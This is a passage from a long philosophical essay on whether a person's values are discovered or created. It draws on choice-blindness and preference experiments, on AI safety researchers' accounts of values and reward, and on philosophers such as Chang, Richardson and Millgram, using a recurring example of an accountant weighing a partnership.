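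A wrong prediction about how an outcome will feel does not usually show that a person's values are hidden from them or unsettled. The assistant professors knew they wanted tenure but were wrong about how it would make them feel. On Marcus's account of wanting, though, someone who mispredicts how much pleasure something will give her has also misjudged what she wants.

### Defending a choice one did not make

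In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to separate people's choices from their explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the picture they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the other picture.

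Participants noticed only 13% of the switches as they happened. Including every case in which someone later said that something had seemed odd raised the total to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those with two or five seconds, but participants did no better when the two faces were very different. The researchers call this failure *choice blindness*. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports it among supermarket shoppers too. The researchers switched the samples of jam or tea that shoppers had just picked, then asked the shoppers to taste or smell their choice again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

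Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between reasons given for the substituted face and reasons given for a real choice. Some people cited a feature that only the substituted face had, so they must have made up the reason after the switch. Others gave reasons that fitted the face they had really chosen, for instance praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the picture they held. Their original preference still had some influence on their explanations, even though they had not noticed the switch.

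In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), forty people chose between the same pairs of faces a second time, with no switches. When the first choice had gone normally, they picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a switch, this fell to 56.6%. When they hadn't noticed the switch, it was only 43.8%, so they picked the face they had originally rejected slightly more often than the one they had chosen.

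The switch helps answer an objection to earlier research. People's ratings of a thing tend to go up after they choose it, and psychologists had long taken this to mean that choosing it makes them like it more. Chen and Risen showed that the ratings could rise even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man has always liked one painting slightly more than another but, by chance, rates them equally at first. He will probably choose the one he likes more and also rate it higher the next time, but his choice didn't cause the increase. Chen and Risen found the same pattern when people chose only after both rounds of rating. This explanation doesn't work for the faces, because people's preferences moved away from the face they had really chosen.

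The participants repeated 93.3% of their normal choices, which they could hardly have done by picking at random. They probably had mild preferences, which a false belief about what they had chosen was enough to change. *The right face at the wrong place* lists several possible mechanisms, including a wish to be consistent and an effect of memory. A mild preference for a stranger's face may be much easier to change than a conviction.

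Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested attitudes closer to convictions. In their first experiment, 140 people in Sweden used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of elementary schools to the national government. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, and participants could correct any answer that looked wrong.

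Participants corrected only half of the altered answers. When they rated the same proposals a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the experimenter had asked to explain their answers than among those who had only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results, and people who were more involved in politics were no better at correcting the answers. The effect of false feedback doesn't always last this long. As Strandberg and colleagues note, Taya and colleagues (2014) found that false feedback shifted people's preferences among faces at first but had no effect a week later.

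At the least, these opinions were less settled than the participants thought. If Ana's sister misremembered a conversation and told her, "You were dead against the partnership in the spring," Ana might start explaining why and end up more opposed to it than she had ever been.

### Prices from arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), the economists Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

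Despite this, nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. They seem to have known which things they preferred without having a definite idea of what each was worth to them in dollars. Similarly, Ana might be certain that she wants more free evenings, even though there is no fact about how much salary she would give up for each one.

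The strength of the effect remains doubtful. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with common consumer goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012). They found that the arbitrary number had very little influence on what people would pay, and none on how they valued simple lotteries. The original experiment therefore illustrates an unsettled value well, but is poor evidence of how common such values are.

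### The same patients, days later

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which involved no deception, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how many violent crimes they had committed. Participants had up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, about two days apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

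For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a person departed from her more common answer. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times had an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest where nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and higher where they were more evenly divided. Even on the harder pairs, people gave their usual answer at least four times in five on average.

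To separate real change from noise, Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person seemed to give each fact in each session. They then applied the resulting rules to 10,000 new pairs and measured how often rules from different sessions agreed. Two rules will sometimes agree by chance, so they corrected for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two rules pick the same patient in 80% of pairs, and chance would produce 50%, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

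Dividing participants at the middle of each measure gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Estimated rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The same, starting from a more complicated rule |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | They kept weighing many facts, with little change |
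| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | They weighed many facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

The 55 people in the third row look most like people with settled values who answered inconsistently when a decision was close. The 153 in the last row look as if their values were changing, but the researchers allow that many of them may have been answering more randomly. That is plausible because they estimated each rule from only 60 answers. If those answers are very noisy, the estimated rule will change from one session to the next even if the person's values stay the same.

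Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability was not just random, because people changed their answers more often on pairs of patients that were difficult for them. But noise could also produce this pattern. In the standard model the researchers use to measure difficulty, the probability of choosing a patient depends on the gap between the two patients' scores. A person picks the higher-scoring patient about 88% of the time when the gap is 2, and picks each patient half the time when there is no gap. Someone whose values never changed would therefore answer least consistently on the hardest pairs.

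It is also unclear why some people simplified their rules. They may have been getting tired, or working out what they thought was most important. Keswani and colleagues say we cannot tell which from any one person's record of choices, because it doesn't include her reasons for changing.

### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose Ana tells her sister on Monday that she will accept a partnership and on Thursday that she will refuse it. She may have wanted to refuse all along and misjudged this on Monday, in which case the change corrects an *error*. She may have had no settled preference on either day and put each answer together from whatever was on her mind, which psychologists call *construction*. Or she may have come to understand something about the job or herself between Monday and Thursday, which would be *learning*.

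Further questions would help to distinguish genuine preferences from answers that don't express any. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) worry that developers train AI systems on ratings of the second kind, and they collect several tests from survey research. People with genuine preferences tend to give the same answer over time and when someone rewords the question, and their answers tend to fit their behaviour and related attitudes. Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many people failed the first test. On several political issues, their answers had little relation to the ones they had given to the same questions months earlier, which suggested that many had no opinion and were answering to be cooperative.

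Ana could fail the same test because she was learning. If a frank conversation with a partner at the firm changed her answer, her inconsistency would be a good sign. But a lasting change that she could explain would not be enough to show that she had learned. The Swedish participants who had argued for their altered answers could also explain their new opinions, and they still leaned towards them a week later, but they did not know how they had come to hold them.

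One way to test a preference is to tell people where it came from and see whether they keep it. In an experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people thought they were choosing between faces they liked equally, though their choices were random. Even after the experimenters told them this, they rated the "chosen" faces higher than they had at the start. Someone who thinks of values as facts to be discovered will probably call this a mistake the participants couldn't correct, while someone who thinks people make their values could call it one way of making them.

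## Whether values are found or made

The people who went on liking a face that chance had picked for them may have been mistaken, or they may have formed a new preference. Which is true depends on what a person is uncertain about when she is uncertain of her values. Ana may be uncertain about the partnership in the way people are uncertain of their blood group, which has an answer even if nobody has tested it. Or she may be like a novelist who doesn't know how her book ends because she hasn't written the ending.

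### Pleasure and disgust as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) defend something close to the first idea. They start from common remarks, such as "I thought I wanted this, but now that I have it, it's dull." Someone who says this is describing a changed belief about her values, not just a lost urge. An animal can learn where to find food by changing its behaviour, without having a picture of anything, but Wentworth and Lorell think people have a picture of their own values and correct it.

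Correcting a mistaken belief about one's own values takes evidence, and it is hard to see what that evidence could be, because facts about the world do not seem to settle what anyone should care about. Wentworth and Lorell's answer is *reward*, the brain signals behind feelings such as enjoyment and disgust. On their view, a person's values are something in her mind, and reward, what she says she wants, and what she chooses are all imperfect signs of them. She treats a pleasant taste as a sign that she values the food, much as she would treat a wet pavement as a sign of rain. Whether pleasure is also evidence that a thing is *worth* wanting is a separate question.

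Their example is a man who tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that he values them. Then someone tells him that escamoles are ant larvae. He pictures himself eating squirming larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. Someone else tells him they are very healthy. He feels nothing in particular about this, but he already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate. Later he thinks about the disgust. He knows he would feel it with any insect in his mouth, which makes it poor evidence about his values, so he raises his estimate again, though he may still feel a little sick.

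Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one of them is present makes the other less likely. Wentworth and Lorell give no figures, but some invented ones show how it works. Suppose the man is at first 50% confident that he values the dish. He also thinks there is a 20% chance that he has a built-in aversion to eating insects, and that this has no bearing on whether he values the dish. His probability of feeling disgust is different in each case:

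| | No built-in aversion | Built-in aversion |
|---|---|---|
| He values the dish | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| He does not value the dish | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If he values the dish, his probability of disgust is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.26. If he doesn't, it is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.91. He initially thought he was as likely to value the dish as not, so once he feels disgust, his confidence that he values it should be 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.91), or about 0.22. He then learns that he has the aversion, so only the right-hand column applies, and his confidence goes back up to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or about 0.49. If he had learned instead that he doesn't have the aversion, it would have fallen to 0.10.

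Ana could treat her relief this way. If she knows she feels lighter whenever any meeting is postponed, the relief is hardly evidence that she wants to refuse. Lawlor's Katherine reasons similarly about her daydreams, though without probabilities.

The calculation depends on the man's earlier choice to count the aversion as a rival to his values rather than as one of them. Another diner might insist that not eating insects is part of who she is, in which case the same disgust would be good evidence of her values. It also depends on there being a fact that the 50% is about. Wentworth and Lorell note that a confused reasoner can have beliefs about where her dog is when she has no dog. She could even follow flawless rules in revising those beliefs.

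Everyday remarks about values do not settle whether values are found or made. Someone who takes up sailing and finds it dull may have been wrong about what sailing is like rather than about what she values. People also say that they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, which sounds like a change rather than a discovery.

### Whether reflection is heading anywhere

If there is a fixed fact about what Ana values, she should get closer to it the more she reflects. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher (not the Alex Byrne of the sushi example), doubts in *Valence & Normativity* (2023) that reflection works this way. On his account, the brain gives each thought a score, which he calls its *valence*. People tend to carry out a plan when the thought of it scores well and drop it when it scores badly. The scores come ultimately from innate drives, such as hunger or the wish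 for admiration, and spread from one thought to another by association.

When someone reflects on how to live, she thinks about how to think as well as about her options. Thoughts such as "I should trust my gut" and "I shouldn't rush to judgment" have a valence too. If she comes to like a way of thinking, that changes the rules for the rest of her thinking, so she could reach different conclusions depending on where she started, or keep cycling through the same ones. Byrnes contrasts this with mathematics, where the axioms fix what follows from them, whichever theorem a person proves first. Byrnes also expects different people to reach different conclusions, because the same drives are stronger in some people than in others.

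Suppose Ana happens to read a book in praise of intuition first. Her dreary picture of Thursday nights will then weigh heavily in everything she thinks afterwards. If she had first talked to an aunt who built a business through years of drudgery, she might have learned to discount that picture. She could reach a calm and lasting conviction either way.

Byrnes argues only that nothing obvious would make reflection converge, and he does not measure how often it fails to. His argument also leaves room for facts about what Ana values today. She may love her free evenings now, whatever she would conclude after ten years of thinking. But if a person's values are what she stands by on reflection, and two equally careful reflections would lead Ana to stand by different things, then her values are unsettled to that extent.

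In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to a computer-generated object that exists only on a television screen. Viewers can still learn about the object, for example by noticing a scratch on it and predicting that the scratch will be there later. It counts as a thing because describing the pictures as one object seen from several angles is much shorter than listing them all. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are real in the same way, with her rewards in place of the pictures, to the extent that a single consistent set of values sums up her pleasures and aversions. They accept that this could be false of somebody, in which case she would have no values to estimate.

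They use the television to separate learning from change. When viewers notice a feathery patch on an object, they have learned something about the object if the patch was also there in earlier footage. If the earlier footage shows the object without the patch, the object has changed. Similarly, a person who believes she values power may find that she is squeamish about trampling on people to get it, and realise that she always would have been. She has learned that she was wrong about her values. Growing old or having a child, by contrast, can change her values by altering the rewards themselves. A drug rush is like half the screen turning blue, which viewers would attribute to the television rather than the object.

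Readers of the post questioned how firm these distinctions are. One gave the example of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it, and then find it rewarding. We could say that a rat's values changed, or that it valued a healthy balance of salt all along. The second description may do better on the test of brevity, but the rat's rewards are the same under both. Another reader described someone who takes an allergy pill and grows increasingly tired. At first he blames the pill for interfering with his work, but a little later he thinks, "To hell with work, I want to sleep." At some point he stops treating the tiredness as interference and starts treating sleep as what he wants, and it isn't clear that he has discovered anything in doing so.

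Wentworth and Lorell's theory is mainly about discovering values, but the comparison with fiction shows how it leaves room for unsettled ones. There is no fact about what Harry Potter ate for breakfast on a day the books don't describe, though an author can settle it by writing it down. If nothing Ana has ever felt bears on how she would trade her evenings against her professional standing, then on this theory there may be no fact about that either.

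### Values in the questions a person asks

What a person finds rewarding may not reveal everything she values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish home and is now an atheist. Her feelings, her choices and what she says all fit a secular life. But when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of each day as starting at sunset. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her old life, because people's values lie partly in how they divide up possibilities before they evaluate any of them. How she divides them also affects what she does, since she may choose a different meal if she asks "meat or dairy?" than if she asks "spicy or not?".

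One might reply that Masha only has an old habit and would be glad to lose it, but Aronowitz's point still matters for anyone trying to find out what she wants. Ana has spent a week asking "partner or not?", which is her firm's question. If she asked instead what she would like an ordinary week to contain, she might find she has clear feelings about it. Changing the question might also change what she ends up wanting.

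### Judgments that help to make themselves true

Suppose Ana wants the partnership and her evenings about equally, and one Monday she concludes that she wants the partnership most. She likes to live up to her view of herself. She tells her sister, starts reading about the firm's finances, and feels a little proud each time she acts like a future partner. All this gives her new motives to accept. By Friday she does want the partnership most, partly because she concluded on Monday that she did.

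A judgment of this kind can make itself true only when the competing desires are close in strength to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that her desire for the partnership has a strength of 50, her desire for free evenings has a strength of 51, and concluding in favour of either one adds 5 to it. Choosing the partnership raises that desire to 55, and choosing free evenings raises that one to 56, so whichever she picks will be the stronger desire by Friday. But if her desire for free evenings had started at 80, concluding in favour of the partnership would have raised that desire only to 55, and she would have been wrong.

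Byrnes describes two ways this could happen in the brain. First, the brain predicts how good a thought should feel from how it felt before, and that prediction becomes the feeling unless an innate drive overrides it. Second, plans that fit a person's favourable view of herself become slightly more appealing. The experiments on choice blindness are better evidence, but they tested judgements of strangers' faces, and nobody has shown that conclusions about a career work the same way.

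Making up one's mind, in Moran's sense, requires more than this. A person has to form the desire by weighing reasons for it, whereas Ana's conclusion on Monday could have been little more than a guess.

### Deciding how to live, and finding the words for it

David Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, holds that people can settle what they want by deciding what to be. On his account, to want something is just to lack something one needs, and what a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A geranium in dry soil wants water. When Henry decides to take up cycling, he comes to want better shoes and more stamina for the hills. These wants come with being a cyclist, without his choosing each one, and he discovers some of them only later, as when he learns from bad experience that he wants spare inner tubes.

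Henry's decision therefore creates wants that he still has to discover. He can also undo them. Hunter describes a football coach who wants more training, in the sense that she needs it to coach well, but the courses would take up all her weekends. She can satisfy the want by taking the courses or get rid of it by giving up coaching.

Wanting in Hunter's sense need not involve desire. A geranium has no desires, and the coach might need the training without wishing for it. Ana could learn from Hunter's account what she will need if she becomes a partner, such as patience with clients and skill in managing the firm's debts, but it would help her less in deciding whether to become one. Hunter does add that everyone needs whatever it takes to be a good person, and that people have some room to decide for themselves what that is.

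The philosopher Charles Taylor examines how people put their feelings into words before they decide. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he describes human beings as self-interpreting animals. He argues that what an experience means to someone does not exist apart from her interpretation of it, and that her interpretation helps to make it what it is. A bruise is still a bruise if someone calls it a burn, but describing a feeling can change the feeling. Suppose Ana has always called her late nights "tiring", and one evening she tells a friend that she feels *used*. She now remembers who went home early on those nights, and the next request makes her angry, where last month she would only have sighed. Describing her feeling has made it more definite than it was.

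Taylor still thinks that people's interpretations of themselves can be confused and incomplete, and that it is worthwhile to replace them with better ones. "Used" might make sense of nine years of late nights, or it might be a word Ana picked up from an article and will soon drop. The Swedish participants give reason for caution, because putting an opinion into words drew them towards it even when it had never been theirs.

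### Commitment where reasons run out

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, goes further than Hunter or Taylor. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argues that a person can create a reason by an act of will. Suppose you are dating Harry, who is heavily sedated in hospital. His bedpan is full and there are no nurses nearby. Before you commit yourself to him, you may see this as the nurses' problem, but afterwards you may see it as a reason to empty the bedpan yourself. Chang thinks you now have a new reason, which comes from your willing Harry's interests to be reasons for you.

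She compares this to giving a new word a meaning. If she stipulates that "glig" means clearly written, interesting and insightful, then it means that when she uses it. A commitment is not just an intention, because intending to cut off your thumb at noon gives you no reason to do it. Nor is it a policy of treating Harry's needs *as if* they were reasons, which would be a kind of pretence. You may also commit yourself without deciding to, and only find out later.

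Chang does not think that people can will themselves a reason for just anything. For example, no act of will can make the fact that you are wearing red shoes a reason to give Harry a kidney. *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Schaab 2019) describes a further limit. Most reasons are *given*, meaning that people have them whatever they will. When the given reasons favour one option, no act of will can make it right to choose the other. A commitment can decide the matter only when the given reasons make neither option better and the two are not exactly equal. Chang's example is Jane, who is choosing between careers in banking and painting. If the given reasons don't settle the choice, she can put her will behind some feature of painting and so come to have most reason to paint.

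In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang uses this to explain why one sensible person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach or go scuba diving. She thinks such differences express who people are, and that psychological facts that merely happen to them do not explain this. A follower of Hume could reply that the two people just have different desires. This reply is weaker in Jane's case because her desires, as far as anyone can tell, leave the choice open.

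Chang's theory is about what people have reason to do, not what they feel like doing. She allows that a woman may be committed to a husband she despises and has no wish to help. If Ana committed herself to the partnership, she might still dread Thursday nights, but she would have an answer of a kind to her evaluative doubt. When she asked whether prestige is worth a working life, she assumed that the answer already existed. Chang would say that if the given reasons leave the question open, Ana may settle it herself.

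### How a person could still be wrong

If Ana makes something her value by judging or willing that it is, she seemingly can't be wrong about it, and a judgment that can't be wrong hardly seems to be about anything. Schaab raises a form of this objection against Chang. A real reason is something a person can fail to act on. But suppose Jane's reason to paint lasts only as long as she wills it, and one day she goes for an interview at a bank. By deciding to go, she seems to have stopped willing the reason, so it no longer exists and she has not failed to act on it. Chang points out that giving up a commitment can have bad consequences, because other people have come to rely on it and the person may owe them something. Schaab replies that this explains how Jane might wrong other people, but not how her commitment to painting could be enough to put her at fault.

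Schaab's own solution is that someone who commits herself also holds herself to account. If Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, his ignoring her demand that he move is different from her withdrawing it. Similarly, Jane can release herself from her commitment to painting, or leave it in place and neglect it. This seems right about ordinary life, where people often reproach themselves for drifting away from something they cared about, but often don't if they thought it over before stopping. But it may be hard for Jane to tell which she has done, since she both makes the demand and ignores it.

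Schaab's repair explains how a person can break a commitment, but Ana is more worried about making the wrong one. The other accounts leave more room for that kind of mistake. If her judgment helps to make itself true, it was at least slightly false when she made it, and it will stay false if the gap between her desires is too large. Hunter's Henry can be wrong about what cycling demands of him. Hunter also imagines Susan, an assassin who believes she needs a weapon. We might say that even this belief is mistaken because she ought not to be an assassin, though Hunter suspects that whether we call it mistaken is a matter of terminology. Chang herself says that a person can will something to be a reason and fail to make it one. Ana would fail in this way if she had overlooked given reasons that were enough to decide the matter.

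So the objection refutes the claim that a person's say-so alone determines her values, but it is much weaker against the claim that her say-so helps determine them.

### Facts that limit the answer without fixing it

The more plausible accounts on each side treat values as partly found and partly made. Wentworth and Lorell's account leaves gaps where there is nothing in a person's feelings to summarise, and Chang's lets the will decide only what given reasons leave open. The experiments with switched faces fit a mixed view fairly well, at least for mild preferences.

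On a mixed view, Ana should look for reasons before she commits herself, but she may not know when to stop looking. Adding a small signing bonus to one job does not help her say which is better, and philosophers often take this as a sign that neither is. But someone holding two sealed envelopes can't say which has more money in it, and adding five dollars to one won't help, even though there is a fact about which has more. So the bonus can't show Ana whether her reasons have run out or she has missed one. If she has a hidden wish to refuse the partnership and mistakes her indecision for an open question, she could commit herself to it and spend years acting against something she cared about all along.

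Examining her values can also change them. If Taylor is right, Ana cannot make a complete list of what she already values before she starts deciding, because listing her values makes some of them more definite. She might do best to treat her descriptions as provisional for a while, and to give more weight to feelings she had before she began describing them.

If Ana's values are unsettled and she takes the pill that ranks her options overnight, she will wake up with a preference, but on Chang's account she will not have committed herself to anything. This gives her a reason to refuse the pill, but not yet a reason to be glad she was unsure. Jane seems to have just as good a reason to paint if she commits herself to it in an afternoon as if she agonises over it for a year. To show that the year of doubt improved her values, a defender of the development view needs to explain how a person can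 reason well or badly about what to pursue.

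## Reasoning about ends

A year of doubt could improve Ana's values only if some ways of thinking about what to pursue are better than others. Nobody disputes that people can reason about how to get what they want, but whether they can also reason about what to want is an old question. Many discussions of it start from Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate "not about ends but about means", which seems to rule out reasoning about what to want. A doctor takes the goal of healing as given and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, until he reaches something he can do himself.

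### What would count as achieving an end

Elsewhere in the same work, Aristotle says that people with practical wisdom deliberate well about what makes for a good life in general. It is hard to see how they could do this just by looking for means, because "a good life" is too vague an end to have means until someone says what it contains.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's Greek allows for this kind of thinking. The phrase that translators usually render as "means" is closer to "what is toward the end", and Wiggins takes it to cover two relations. Something can bring an end about, as a cloak keeps the cold off. It can also be a *constituent* of an end, so that having it is already having part of the end. Singing in a choir, for instance, is part of a musical life rather than a cause of it. If Wiggins is right, Aristotle thought that people deliberate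 about what would count as achieving their ends. Sylvan (2020), in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, reads Kolnai's earlier *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) as going further and claiming that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, thinks Aristotle meant it literally when he wrote that we do not deliberate about ends. He repeatedly distinguishes the end from "what is toward the end", and he would have had no reason to do so if deliberating about the second included deciding what the end is. She argues that he kept the word "deliberate" for practical matters within our power, and used other verbs, such as "examine" and "define", for inquiry into what a good life is. In her view, he thought that human nature gives us our ends, so we cannot choose them, but we can still reason about them. The two sides therefore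 agree that people can think rationally about what a good life consists in, and disagree about whether Aristotle would have called it deliberation. For Ana, the important question is how such thinking could go well or badly.

Ana needs to do some reasoning about ends before she can look for means. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system in which a traveller would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without stopping or changing. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) imagines a commuter who hears this description and says we should build it. The right reply is "build what?", since no supplier can bid to make a part until someone has decided what the machine is. Ana has told her sister that she wants "a successful life", which is about as vague an end as the commuter's.

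### Making a vague end more definite

*Specification* is reasoning that makes a vague end more definite. Roughly, one end specifies another when anything that achieves the first also achieves the second, and the first adds something relevant about what the person is to do or have, or how, or when. Owning a cottage by the sea specifies owning a house, because anyone who owns the cottage owns a house. Saving for a deposit is only a means to owning a house, not a specification of it, because a person can save the money and never buy.

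Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents this relation as an alternative both to finding means and to deducing what to do from a rule. He points out that the ends people start with need not apply strictly to every possible act. When Ana says she wants her evenings free, she doesn't mean every evening, whatever happens. If she narrows this to "most weekday evenings", she makes her end more precise without breaking a rule or making an exception to one.

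A vague end has many possible specifications, so she needs a way to choose among them. In his doctoral thesis, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson had proposed that a person should specify an end so that *all* her ends fit together as well as possible. She does not need a complete list of them, because a trained eye for the situation in front of her will help remind her which ones are at stake.

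Suppose Ana considers three versions of "a successful life": reaching the top of her firm, having enough money not to worry, and being an accountant whose clients trust her work. She compares each with the other things she cares about, including careful work and free evenings. The first conflicts with free evenings, and also with careful work, because the people at the top of her firm spend their days winning new clients and leave the careful work to others. The second allows free evenings, but she already has enough money not to worry, and it gives her no reason to care how well she does her job. The third makes careful work part of success and doesn't obviously rule out free evenings.

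She can specify her other ends too. When she asks what she wants the evenings for, she thinks of choir on Tuesdays and supper with her sister on Fridays. These take up two evenings a week, and she had been trying to keep five free. She can now ask the firm whether a partner could keep her own clients and leave on time twice a week. If the answer is yes, the partnership may fit her ends rather well. Otherwise, she has a better reason to refuse it than a vague sense of dread.

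Ana has not scored her ends and added up the results, though the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought rational choice needed a common measure of this kind. Richardson replies that some of people's firmest judgments are quite concrete, as Garver explains in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of the same name. Ana might be surer that she was right to leave work early for her father's seventieth birthday than she is of any principle about careers and families. Such judgments can count against a specification without anyone measuring them.

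Some philosophers who agree that people specify their ends have doubted that doing so is reasoning. Kolnai called it "shot through with arbitrariness". Sarah Broadie, a scholar of Aristotle, argued that a definite end cannot follow from a vague one. "I want a successful life" implies nothing about clients, even when combined with facts or truths of logic. A premise such as "success is having clients who trust you" would fill the gap, but Ana would then have to say where she got it.

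Broadie makes a good argument against the idea that specification is deduction. The argument is less worrying if a conclusion can be well supported without following strictly from the premises, as a doctor's diagnosis usually is. Ana had a reason for rejecting the version of success that was only about money. She might also find two versions that fit equally well, and then reasoning would have narrowed the choice without settling it. This would be a natural place for the kind of commitment Chang describes.

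A more serious worry is that Ana could make her ends fit together very well by ceasing to care about her evenings. One reply is that coherence takes more than an absence of conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a similar method for testing beliefs against one another, in which acceptable coherence requires some beliefs to support or explain others. If Ana simply dropped some of her ends, she might have few left to support one another. But ambition, money and long hours support one another very well, so a woman who cares only about getting ahead may have a more unified set of ends than one who loves her work, her garden and her brothers.

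Richardson could answer that dropping an end is not a way of fitting it in. That seems right, but people sometimes have to give ends up, and then they need a reason to drop one rather than another. Garver describes someone who begins by wanting to be a doctor and finds that the more she sees of medicine, the better law school looks. She changes her mind because of what she has seen of medical training and practice, not to make her ends tidier. Fit alone does not answer the objection about dropping good ends, and people probably also need experience to decide which ends to keep.

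Specification does better against the objection that every revision rests on some deeper end that stays the same. A follower of Hume may say that the would-be doctor always wanted a respected profession and has only found a better means to it. Millgram replies to this kind of argument in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993). Suppose he wants a blender but decides, on reflection, that he would rather have a food processor. The objector says he really wanted a glitzy kitchen appliance. After more thought he decides to buy expensive spices, so the objector has to say he really wanted excitement in the kitchen. If this goes on, the supposed deeper desire becomes something like a desire for happiness. Millgram calls this a "dummy goal" because it has no content until the person works out what her happiness would consist in, so appealing to it doesn't remove the need for specification.

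The objector could still claim that each revision depends on several ordinary desires rather than a single deep one. This is presumably true at any moment, since Ana has to judge her idea of success by something. But this week she can judge it by her love of careful work, and next month she can ask whether her idea of careful work is mostly a fear of criticism. Richardson holds, in a passage Garver quotes, that such an argument doesn't have to stop at any particular place; the person decides when to stop.

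### Learning from what one enjoys

Broadie asked where a person could get a premise about what counts as achieving her end. In the 1993 paper, Millgram answers that she can often go and find out. In his example, he wants an entertaining evening, and Mummenschanz, a troupe that mimes inanimate objects, is performing nearby. A friend's description of the show doesn't tell him whether it would entertain him. He can buy a ticket and see, or he can rely on the friend's word that it is very funny, which is based on the friend's experience.

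His main example is an acquaintance called Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after office plants. When she came across a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, she tried to save it because she thought keeping down replacement costs was an important part of her job. She pruned it, cleared away the dead material, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she found this "a big thrill". She concluded that she liked the challenge of bringing living things back to health through her own skill and persistence, and she decided that her next job would involve treating and nurturing them. Her wish to save her employer money had led her to want to care for trees for their own sake.

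Millgram calls this way of reasoning *practical induction*. In ordinary induction, someone who has seen many ravens, all black, concludes that ravens are black. Michelle reasoned from "reviving this tree was worth doing" to "reviving living things is worth doing". Her starting point was already a judgment about what is worthwhile, and so was her conclusion.

On his account, the pleasure she felt was the first of these judgments. He compares it to opening a refrigerator and seeing milk inside. A person who sees the milk believes it is there without inferring this from another belief, and she will be hard to talk out of it. When she enjoys an activity, she comes to take it as desirable in the same direct way. Millgram uses "pleasure" to mean something like the feeling that work is going well and that one doesn't have to force oneself to do it, which a person can have without noticing. He doesn't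 mean a sensation, since skiing and dozing in the sun have no particular sensation in common.

The opposite feeling can be informative too. A woman Millgram calls Pat was waiting tables in New York while trying to make a career as a dancer. She started each job with enthusiasm, came to hate it, fought with her boss and lost the job. She cried all the time and couldn't manage to pay her rent or run her errands. Eventually she realized that the things that were good for her were going easily, and on the first day of yet another waitressing job she left before taking an order. She went to work for an architect and danced in the evenings. Pat described her misery as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing, not as something she had chosen to avoid.

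A weakness of this method is that Michelle can generalise correctly only if she knows what she is pleased *about*, and that can be hard to work out. It had taken her a long time to identify what was making her miserable. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right were wrong about what had influenced them, and Michelle might similarly have been wrong that she was enjoying the challenge, if what pleased her was her supervisor's praise. She could check by reviving a tree that nobody else had noticed and seeing whether she was still pleased.

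### Whether Michelle was only after pleasure

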